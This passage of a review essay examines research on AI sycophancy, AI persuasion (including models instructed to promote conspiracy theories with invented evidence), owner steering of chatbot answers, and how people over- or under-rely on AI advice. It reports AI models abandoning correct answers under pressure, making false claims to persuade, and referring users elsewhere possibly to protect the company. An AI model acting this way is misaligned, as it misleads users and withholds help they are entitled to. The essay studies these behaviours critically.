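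When the question called for advice, the models often responded to an objection by referring the user to someone else. They did this in 57% of replies about health and 49% about law, but only about 14% about politics, where there is no obvious profession to refer people to.

Giving way does good only if models yield more to correct objections than to mistaken ones. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested this on nine models by adding a remark, without reasons, that experts or most people favoured one of two answers. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when the remark favoured the right answer, and abandoned 32% of their right answers when it favoured the wrong one. GPT-4o was more discriminating, correcting 21% of its wrong answers and abandoning 6% of its right ones.

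Despite those figures, objecting without evidence is not a useful way to catch errors, because the user learns very little whether the model backs down or stands firm. GPT-4o got about 85% of its factual answers right at first, so it had many more right answers than wrong ones to abandon. If someone objected to every answer, it would abandon about 5.4 right answers and 3.2 wrong ones in every 100. When it backed down, its first answer would have been right about 63% of the time. When it stood firm, the chance that it was right would rise only from 85% to 87%.

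On moral questions, the nine models changed their answers equally often after both kinds of remark, correcting 37% of their wrong answers and abandoning 37% of their right ones. "Right" here means matching the label in a standard set of moral questions, which the models did only 50% of the time before any pressure, the rate expected from guessing. If the labels had so little to do with the models' initial answers, we would expect these equal rates, so they don't show that the models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad. More worryingly, when a model had put more than 90% probability on a right answer, a misleading remark still overturned 41% of the moral answers, compared with 19% of the factual ones.

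*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 78 dilemmas with no agreed answer. Each model gave its position on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for a different one. Models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards a position one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards one four or more points away. The newer models moved towards the argued position over a wider range of distances before they began to resist.

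This needn't be a fault, since a reasonable person also takes a view close to their own more seriously than a distant one. But it suggests how Helen, the head teacher, could mislead herself. If she argues for permanent exclusion and the assistant thinks the boy should stay, it will probably keep its position. If she argues for one day at home, then three, then a fortnight, it may agree to each increase. Wang and Koch tested only single arguments, so this prediction about a series is a guess. Helen can protect herself by writing down the assistant's first verdict and accepting a change only if she can name the new fact or reason that caused it. She should then state it neutrally in a new conversation and see whether the verdict changes there too.

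### Persuasion in either direction

A sycophantic assistant adapts its answers to the user's views, whereas a persuasive one changes what the user thinks. It may do so by giving reasons, so people who judge the arguments for themselves instead of deferring have no special protection.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size was not statistically significant. GPT-4o with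 its safeguards in place was about as persuasive as the stripped version in both directions.

Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When the researchers later asked people to draft social media posts, hearing the case against a theory changed what they were willing to share far more than hearing the case for it. But people rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger, so their impressions were again a poor guide to whether a conversation had helped them.

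In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Promoting a theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really do so, and often argued against it. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Even without the instruction, most of its claims in favour of the theories were accurate.

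Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, a second conversation rebutted the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But these corrections came immediately, from researchers who knew exactly which claims were false, and a person misled at home gets no such follow-up.

The fourth experiment used four leading models from around the start of 2026, with their normal safeguards but with permission to invent evidence.

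| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so developers can evidently build a model that resists this use. Of the other three, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief in the theory the most, another sign that an assistant can mislead people without lying much.

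In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model persuasive, testing 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the right instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual mattered less. Packing the conversation with information worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A reader faced with dozens of factual claims can't check them all, and may take their number as a sign that the case is strong.

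The results show that whoever writes a chatbot's instructions could use it to mislead users, who probably wouldn't notice. They don't show that ordinary chatbots try to mislead people, because Costello and colleagues instructed theirs to do so and chose undecided participants. The same persuasive ability is also useful for talking people out of false beliefs.

If an assistant changes a user's mind on something important, the user can open a new conversation and ask for the strongest case on the other side. They can also check the two or three claims the argument depends on against another source. True claims can still mislead, so it helps to ask what each one leaves out. For example, if a theory rests on a company's secret payment to an official, it matters whether the company made the same payment to everybody.

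### What the developers' rules say

Every developer has to decide how its assistant should handle questions on which people disagree, and some publish their rules, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

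In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the spec's new passages on the user's own judgement. According to these passages, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment" for theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. OpenAI had said of an earlier edition that the model should give thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda", and Mowshowitz finds the new edition similar in philosophy and practice.

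Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules. The constitution asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, partly because Claude talks to so many people at once. On divisive political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself. Where the evidence is clear, however, Claude should say so, even if that is unwelcome. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection; for example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it.

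Ruth would probably notice little difference. Under either document, an assistant should help her think about the beech and leave the decision to her. OpenAI is more concerned that the model might override her choice, and Anthropic is also concerned about how she makes it.

Developers still influence answers when their assistants present balanced views. The developer must decide which questions are contested and which are settled, and an assistant that gives no verdict still selects the considerations it lists. Treating the settled safety of a vaccine as an open question misleads users even if the assistant states no opinion. The company's interests can also shape answers. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. That would give the company a motive to have the model send people to a doctor even when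 it could answer well, though caution on the patient's behalf would produce the same advice.

Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders object to them. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how models should behave, and changed some of the rules they disagreed with. But the rules only describe how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully live up to the October edition of its rules, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

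### When an owner changes the answer

*How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (*New York Times*, 2025) describes a clear case of a developer steering a chatbot's answers. In July 2025 a user complained that Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low fertility rates, which Musk has worried about in public for years.

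Low fertility is not an absurd answer, and misinformation was not obviously a better one. But the evidence had not changed overnight. Anyone who deferred to Grok on both days would have changed their mind because its owner disliked the first answer, and an owner can make such a change for every user at once. A test of Grok's general knowledge would not have detected the change.

Governments can steer answers too. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values". Alnasser and colleagues found that models from Chinese developers kept their answers 76% of the time when users objected, compared with 58% for American models. This difference in firmness isn't evidence of political control, and they caution that it may reflect the particular models they tested.

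Steering is most likely on questions where the assistant's owner or its government has a stake. Nadia could ask an assistant about its maker's lawsuits, its owner's politics and its home government's worst episodes, and compare the answers with those of an assistant whose owner has different interests. She should save the answers and ask again after an update. If an answer has changed, she can ask what new evidence supports it and look that evidence up. An assistant that shows no sign of steering on these subjects could still be steered on one she didn't ask about, but she would have better grounds for trusting it on housing benefit, where its owner has little to gain from a wrong answer.

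## Measuring deference on questions of fact

Daniel, the bird photographer, could measure his own reliance on the assistant by also recording, for each disagreement, whose answer he finally went with. Researchers do the same with hundreds of people at a time, using questions whose answers they already know.

### First answer, advice, final answer

In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then gives a final answer. Psychologists first used this design to study advice from people. Studies with an AI adviser became common around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. In 20 of them, participants answered before they saw the advice.

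When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move. Suppose Daniel photographs a flock of starlings and guesses that it contains 200 birds. The assistant estimates 300, and he settles on 280. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from his first estimate to the advice that he moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (280 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.8

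A weight of 0 means that he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that he adopted it. Whether 0.8 is too much depends on how well each of them counts birds. If neither tends to guess high or low, and their errors are independent, Daniel does best with a weight of d²/(d² + a²), where d is the typical size of his errors and a is the typical size of the assistant's. That gives 0.5 if they are equally good, and 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 if the assistant's errors are half the size of his. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) note in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that people typically move only about a third of the way towards a human adviser's estimate, even when averaging the two estimates would be more accurate.

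The average weight that people give to advice can mislead. If half the participants ignore the advice and the other half adopt it completely, the average is 0.5, although nobody moved halfway toward the advice.

The design has weaknesses too. People may change an answer just because they see the question a second time. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on one day, first alone and then with a language model, so part of any improvement could have come from the second look. Adding a group that answers twice without advice would measure this effect. The design also makes people commit to an answer first, which may make them less willing to give it up, whereas most chatbot users ask before they have an answer of their own.

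When a question has a right answer, researchers often count how many participants switch to the assistant's answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that this count doesn't show whether they were right to switch. Researchers also need the overreliance rate, which is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and the underreliance rate, which is the share of right advice that they reject.

Both are best calculated from disagreements only. If Daniel and the assistant independently mistake a willow warbler for a chiffchaff, his error didn't come from the assistant. Yet Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments used a method that counts such a case as overreliance.

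### Forty disagreements

Suppose Daniel and the assistant disagree about 40 birds. Each bird is either a willow warbler or a chiffchaff, so either he or the assistant is right about each one. The assistant is right about 30, and Daniel switches to its answer in 27 of those cases. It is wrong about the other 10, and he switches in 8 of those, so his overreliance rate is 80%. Even so, he ends up with 19 more correct answers than he started with, because switching corrected 27 mistakes and introduced 8.

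If he has the same habits but the assistant is right about only 10 of the 40, he corrects 9 mistakes and makes 24 new ones, so he ends up with 15 fewer correct answers than he started with.

| | Assistant right in 30 of 40 | Assistant right in 10 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to a right answer | 27 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| Switches to a wrong answer | 8 of 10 | 24 of 30 |
| Underreliance rate | 10% | 10% |
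| Overreliance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Change in correct answers | +19 | −15 |

An overreliance rate alone therefore doesn't show that anyone has come to harm. We also need the underreliance rate and the share of disagreements in which the assistant is right. Given his habits, Daniel gains as long as that share is above about 47%.

A lower overreliance rate can even leave him worse off. Suppose he reads about chatbots' mistakes and becomes more sceptical, so he follows only 4 of the 10 wrong answers but also only 18 of the 30 right ones. His overreliance rate has halved, but his gain has dropped from 19 to 14. He would gain more by getting better at telling right advice from wrong. At first he could hardly tell them apart, following 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong. Switching in 35 of the 40 cases at random would have given him an expected gain of 17.5, only slightly less than the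 19 he achieved.

Researchers sometimes report overreliance even when a model's help has not made people less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions, most of which the model got wrong. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and only the larger gain was statistically significant. The paper treats this difference as a sign of overreliance, but people did no worse with the model's help on the questions it got wrong.

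### Earlier findings about machines

Concern about overreliance on machines began in aviation. Researchers there described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it, and others later found it in medicine, as *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the armed forces and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention, since busy people are especially likely to skip checking the machine's recommendations (*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026)).

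Later experiments seemed to give conflicting results on whether people trust machines too much or too little. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites the two best-known findings. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, which they called algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. The findings are compatible if people start out trusting a machine and lose that trust when they see it make an error. But most of these machines gave only a number or a label, whereas a chatbot also gives arguments for its answer.

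### People who could ask a chatbot

Shaw and Nave tested how people use a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. Their three experiments and a small supplementary sample covered 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers. They used seven questions that invite a quick wrong answer. In a famous example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

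Participants could consult GPT-4o on each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, with 359 participants, those with access consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

People got 45.8% of the questions right without the chatbot, 71.0% with a chatbot set to answer correctly, and 31.5% with one set to answer incorrectly. Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

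Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and deliberation. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than a current model would be on such questions, yet people with access to it still averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for people without it. If the gains from its right answers and the losses from its wrong ones stayed the same, access would raise the average score whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time.

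The 80% figure also overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Participants didn't answer the question before seeing the chatbot's answer, and many people think of its wrong answer, 10 cents, unaided, so some of those who "followed" it would have written that anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of how much the chatbot misled them.

In one of the other two experiments, 485 people could use the chatbot on all but one question, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per question. In the other, 450 people had the same access, and about half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they were right.

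| Conditions | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30-second limit | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the two rows about time, the chatbot columns cover only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, so they show larger effects. Time pressure made everyone less accurate, but people who consulted a chatbot that was right were still far more accurate in 30 seconds than unaided people with no time limit.

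Pay and feedback made people more careful. People given both rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group given neither, and they also followed slightly more of its right ones. The experiment can't show whether pay or feedback helped, because no group received just one of them. Together they helped even more on the question people answered alone, so the chatbot's wrong answers left people about 19 points below their unaided accuracy with pay and feedback, compared with about 12 points without. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because the unaided figures rest on one question per person, but wrong answers clearly still made careful people less accurate.

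Deference also correlated with personal traits. Across the experiments, people who said they trusted AI more depended more on whether the chatbot was right. People who enjoy hard thinking, and people who scored well on a two-minute intelligence test, depended on it less. However, neither enjoyment of thinking nor the test score predicted who followed the chatbot in the experiment on time pressure.

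Someone who follows a wrong answer may have checked it and missed the error. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and find that nearly all studies measure reliance but few measure doubt or checking directly. To see how people handle wrong answers, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, inserted errors into a chatbot's answers and recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people working with it. The people who let more errors through tended to skip the task instructions and paste in whole passages, which looks like uncritical acceptance. But some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question before accepting the error.

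### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people's answers were right, but not whether they were willing to leave a question unanswered. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people on suspension of judgement, which means declining to answer because one does not know enough. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They chose details that people seldom write about online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered the questions incorrectly almost every time.

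In the first experiment, people without the assistant suspended judgement on 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it suspended judgement on only 6%. A later experiment with 812 people also measured confidence. When nothing depended on the answers, average confidence rose from 29.6 out of 100 without the assistant to 75.9 with it, though only about 10% of the answers given with it were right. A small part of that rise may come from people answering questions they would otherwise have left blank.

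The assistant was nearly always wrong, so its accuracy can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know". On these questions, across the experiments without money at stake, people with the assistant answered more questions but got only 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some of them must have given up answers they knew or would have guessed. The marking may exaggerate this, since "a car" counted as correct for Monica's vehicle. Someone guessing alone could easily have written that, while someone copying the assistant might have written "a Fiat 500", which is wrong.

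But because the researchers chose questions that the assistant would get wrong, the results can't show how often people go wrong in ordinary use, or that these people were unreasonable. They didn't know how the questions had been chosen. If an assistant gets 80% of film questions right, it is sensible to accept its answer to each of them, including those that turn out to be wrong. The newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues checked, including GPT-5.5, were often right on these questions, though all of them failed on Monica's vehicle. With a good assistant, we should hope that fewer people say "I don't know", because more of them would know. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the advice is usually right.

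The first two experiments also had no penalty for a wrong answer, so a doubtful participant had no reason to leave a question blank. The versions with money are therefore more informative. People gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to answer only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with the assistant still declined only 2% of the questions and got 17% right. They lost an average of about 6 cents a question, compared with about 1 cent for people without the assistant.

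Reminding people of the money before every question helped a little. They consulted the assistant less, and those who had it suspended judgement on 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for those without it. In the last experiment the advice appeared whether or not people asked for it, as AI summaries now do above search results. With no money at stake, suspension fell from 35% to 1%.

### Learning whether an assistant deserves trust

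Neither set of experiments gave people much chance to learn how good their assistant was. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did. In its first two experiments, 251 students answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. The chatbot was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, which the student felt unsure about, it always disagreed with the student. The researchers told students the correct answer after each conversation in only one of the two experiments.

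| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Switched on the fifth, with feedback | Switched on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Four right | 95% | 90% |
| Two right | 80% | 88% |
| None right | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, students followed a chatbot that had been wrong all four times as readily as one that had always been right. With feedback they became more cautious, but most still followed the inaccurate one on a question they felt unsure about.

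In a third experiment, with 420 students, the chatbot argued for a wrong answer to the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among students who got feedback, 67% switched if the chatbot had been right before, and 21% if it had been wrong. Among students who got no feedback, 38% switched if it had been right and 48% if it had been wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

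Some students saw only a one-line message naming the supposed correct answer. Only 17% of them switched on the last question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. This helps to separate deference from being convinced by reasons, because the message offered only the assistant's word, so the students who followed it were deferring. Many of those who switched after a conversation seem to have needed an argument, or something else in the conversation, before they gave up an answer they were sure of. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with getting students to switch.

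In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and every participant got feedback. Participants weren't told which adviser they had, though 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with their adviser 83% of the time when it was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a human. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages, which may partly explain the difference.

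The last question gives both reliance rates, because the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right half the time. People rejected 22% of GPT-5's right advice and followed 63% of its wrong advice. With human advisers, they rejected 35% of the right advice and followed 33% of the wrong. Over 100 such disagreements, GPT-5 would add a net 7 or 8 correct answers, and a human adviser about 16. People seem to have been better at spotting a human adviser's bad arguments, although the difference in how well they told true claims from false was not statistically significant. GPT-5 was wrong half the time only because the researchers told it to be, so an ordinary user would gain much more by following its advice.

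These results fit both older findings about algorithms. On the first question, before either kind of adviser had a track record, people who disagreed with GPT-5 switched to its answer 83% of the time, while those who disagreed with a human adviser switched 50% of the time. Trust mostly started high and fell only when people saw errors, but few chatbot users are shown the correct answers after each conversation.

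### Doctors and wrong advice

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants had no special expertise. One might expect experts to notice more of an assistant's mistakes, and mistakes matter more in medicine.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

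However, the set-up encouraged trust. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. A system that is right 70% of the time has only about a 3% chance of starting with ten correct answers in a row, so the early record was misleading. The radiologists' trust was therefore more reasonable than the results make it look, although they had the mammograms in front of them and reading mammograms is their job.

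*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that found the same pattern as Shaw and Nave's experiments. Right advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. According to the review, right advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable, but this presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

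Trials in working clinics can show whether doctors behave this way with real patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. If the specialists had copied its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of colleagues who worked without it. A program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, which the researchers call compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. The result does count against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot's assessments usually matched what the doctors would have written anyway, or if the doctors barely read them.

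### Rejecting advice that is right

Doctors can also make too little use of a good assistant. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and those with only their usual resources had 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

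Some of the physicians may have seen a better answer and rejected it, which is underreliance. Others may never have seen it, because a physician who types in three symptoms gets advice about those three, while the model working alone had the whole case. A later trial did find a modest improvement when doctors used GPT-4 on patient-care tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

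The same gap appears among people with no medical training. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their usual resources. A model's score on a medical test is therefore a poor predictor of how well its users will do.

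*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI systems that combine several kinds of data, provides clearer evidence of underreliance because everyone saw the advice. The AI was right 75% of the time, so participants would have been too if they had always followed it. Instead, they overrode it in 30.5% of cases, and about two thirds of the advice they rejected was right. Even if they reached the correct answer every time they rejected wrong advice, they were right only about 64% of the time.

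By the usual measure these participants were also overreliant, since they followed 61% of the wrong advice. A warning to be more sceptical might have lowered that figure, but it could also have led them to reject more of the right advice, which was three times as common. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but not well enough to make overriding the AI worthwhile.

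## Measuring deference on moral questions and taste

Because the patient's actual condition is known, researchers can measure how often doctors wrongly reject a diagnosis. They have no equivalent way to check whether Helen, the head teacher, should exclude a pupil after a fight. If she follows an assistant's advice to keep him, they can record that she changed her mind, but they can't count the change as an error.

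Researchers can test deference without knowing the right answer by giving people opposite advice on the same question. If those who read "exclude him" and those who read "keep him" both move towards the advice they got, some of them must have moved the wrong way. Researchers can also vary the adviser's name, track record or reasons to see which changes how far people move. Such experiments measure how strongly advice influences people, but not how often an ordinary assistant moves them the wrong way, because an ordinary assistant doesn't choose its advice at random.

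### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

An early experiment used a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a man off a footbridge to stop it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, showed people an answer from ChatGPT that either supported or opposed the sacrifice, and attributed it to either ChatGPT or a human adviser. According to Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, the advice affected how acceptable people found the sacrifice, and the effect was equally strong for both attributions.

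Landes and colleagues used everyday moral problems because few people ever face dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a bridge. In one problem, someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. In their first study, 189 people in the UK read six such problems, each with four sentences of advice. The advice always favoured the selfish choice for some participants and the generous choice for others. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but some participants thought it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants used a slider to show what they thought should be done, and the researchers scored their answers from −50 for the selfish choice to 50 for the generous one.

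Answers were 13 to 15 points more selfish after selfish advice than after generous advice, and labelling the adviser as human or AI made no significant difference. Yet participants rated the human adviser as more reliable (58 out of 100, against 51 for the AI). Landes and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive, which is a little too strong. With only 189 participants, the results are also consistent with a gap of about eight points between the human's influence and the AI's, more than half the effect of the advice itself.

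Helen could try a version of this experiment on 20 old cases whose details she has half forgotten. For each case, she tosses a coin, asks the assistant for the best argument for exclusion if it lands heads or against exclusion if it lands tails, and then decides. If she sides with the assistant's argument in 15 or more cases, the assistant is probably swaying her, since that would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. She still wouldn't know whether she was deferring, though, because the arguments might have been good ones.

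### A bad record and bad reasons

In their second study, Landes and colleagues tested whether people discount an adviser that has just given them useless advice. First, 490 people answered either the laptop problem or a similar one about a used car. They then asked "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o, two questions of their own and read its advice on one further problem. The researchers had instructed the model to give useful advice to some people and useless advice to others. One participant, whose teammates weren't doing their share of a project, was advised to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Finally, everyone read sensible advice on the original problem and answered it again.

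Participants noticed the difference in quality. Before they saw the final advice, they rated the useless adviser −33 and the useful one 38 on a scale from −50 to 50. But the adviser's record had no significant effect on how far the final advice moved them.

The average change was 18.5 points on the 100-point slider. That figure exaggerates the influence of the advice, because it counts movement in either direction. Someone who moved ten points away from the advice adds as much to it as someone who moved ten points towards it. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model give the average movement towards the advice:

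| Final advice | Adviser had been useful | Adviser had been useless |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the generous choice | 6 points | 11 points |
| Favoured the selfish choice | 18 points | 18 points |

These four figures average about 13. That may be too high or too low, because no group answered twice without advice.

The third study varied the reasons given with the advice. This time all 663 participants had a useful adviser, and its final advice always favoured the selfish choice. Some people got the same sensible reasons as before. Others got a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral description of the problem to keep the text the same length. The rest got absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

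People who read the bare recommendation moved about 7 points towards the selfish choice. Those who read good reasons moved about 10, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who read absurd reasons moved 7 points towards the generous choice. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

*Justification optional*, a 2026 experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl with 1,269 people, also found that people accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons. This held whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a person, so any tendency to ignore reasons isn't specific to advice from machines.

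### How much of this is deference

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes and colleagues argue that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if they see nothing wrong with it, follow the recommendation itself rather than the reasons for it.

The second study doesn't fit this description very well. People who defer to a source should stop listening once it proves worthless. These participants had just seen their adviser recommend interpretive dance, yet its final advice still influenced them, as it would if they were judging each piece of advice on its content. They may also have decided that the adviser had improved, since their rating of it rose from −33 to about 1 after they read one sensible answer from it.

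The third study is better evidence of deference, because the bare recommendation offered only the adviser's word. But the neutral description mentioned both prices, so people could easily have thought of the reasons for selling a laptop for $300 instead of $200 themselves. A fairer test would use a problem with a decisive consideration that most people overlook, and compare advice that mentions it with advice that doesn't.

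The results also allow for the possibility that reasons had some effect. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that good reasons could have added between zero and about 7 points, the upper end of which would have doubled the effect of a recommendation without reasons.

The effect was small. Across the groups that got good reasons or none, the average answer fell from 25 to 17, still on the generous side of the slider. If we treat the advice as pointing to the selfish end, people moved 8.4 of the 75.3 points towards it. That is a weight of advice of about 0.11, compared with the typical third for a human adviser's estimate of a number. The comparison is loose, because "sell it online" doesn't have to mean the end of the slider, and an average can hide a few people who changed their minds completely. Still, Landes and colleagues count it as deference only when people give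 an adviser's word considerable weight as evidence, and 0.11 isn't considerable. They themselves call the persuasion "far from overriding", so their title would be more accurate if it said that people were nudged by AI moral advice.

### Stronger pressure

Advice sways people more when it argues directly against what they have just said. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) asked 130 people in Japan about the footbridge dilemma and a milder version in which someone diverts the trolley with a switch. An experimenter reminded each person of their answer, then had them read aloud a ChatGPT argument against it. About 32% reversed their judgement on the switch and 37% on the footbridge.

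These figures are hard to compare with the laptop results. Participants answered on a six-point scale, so even a move from "somewhat appropriate" to "somewhat inappropriate" counted as a reversal. No participants read the same arguments attributed to a human, and some may have changed their answers because an experimenter was sitting beside them.

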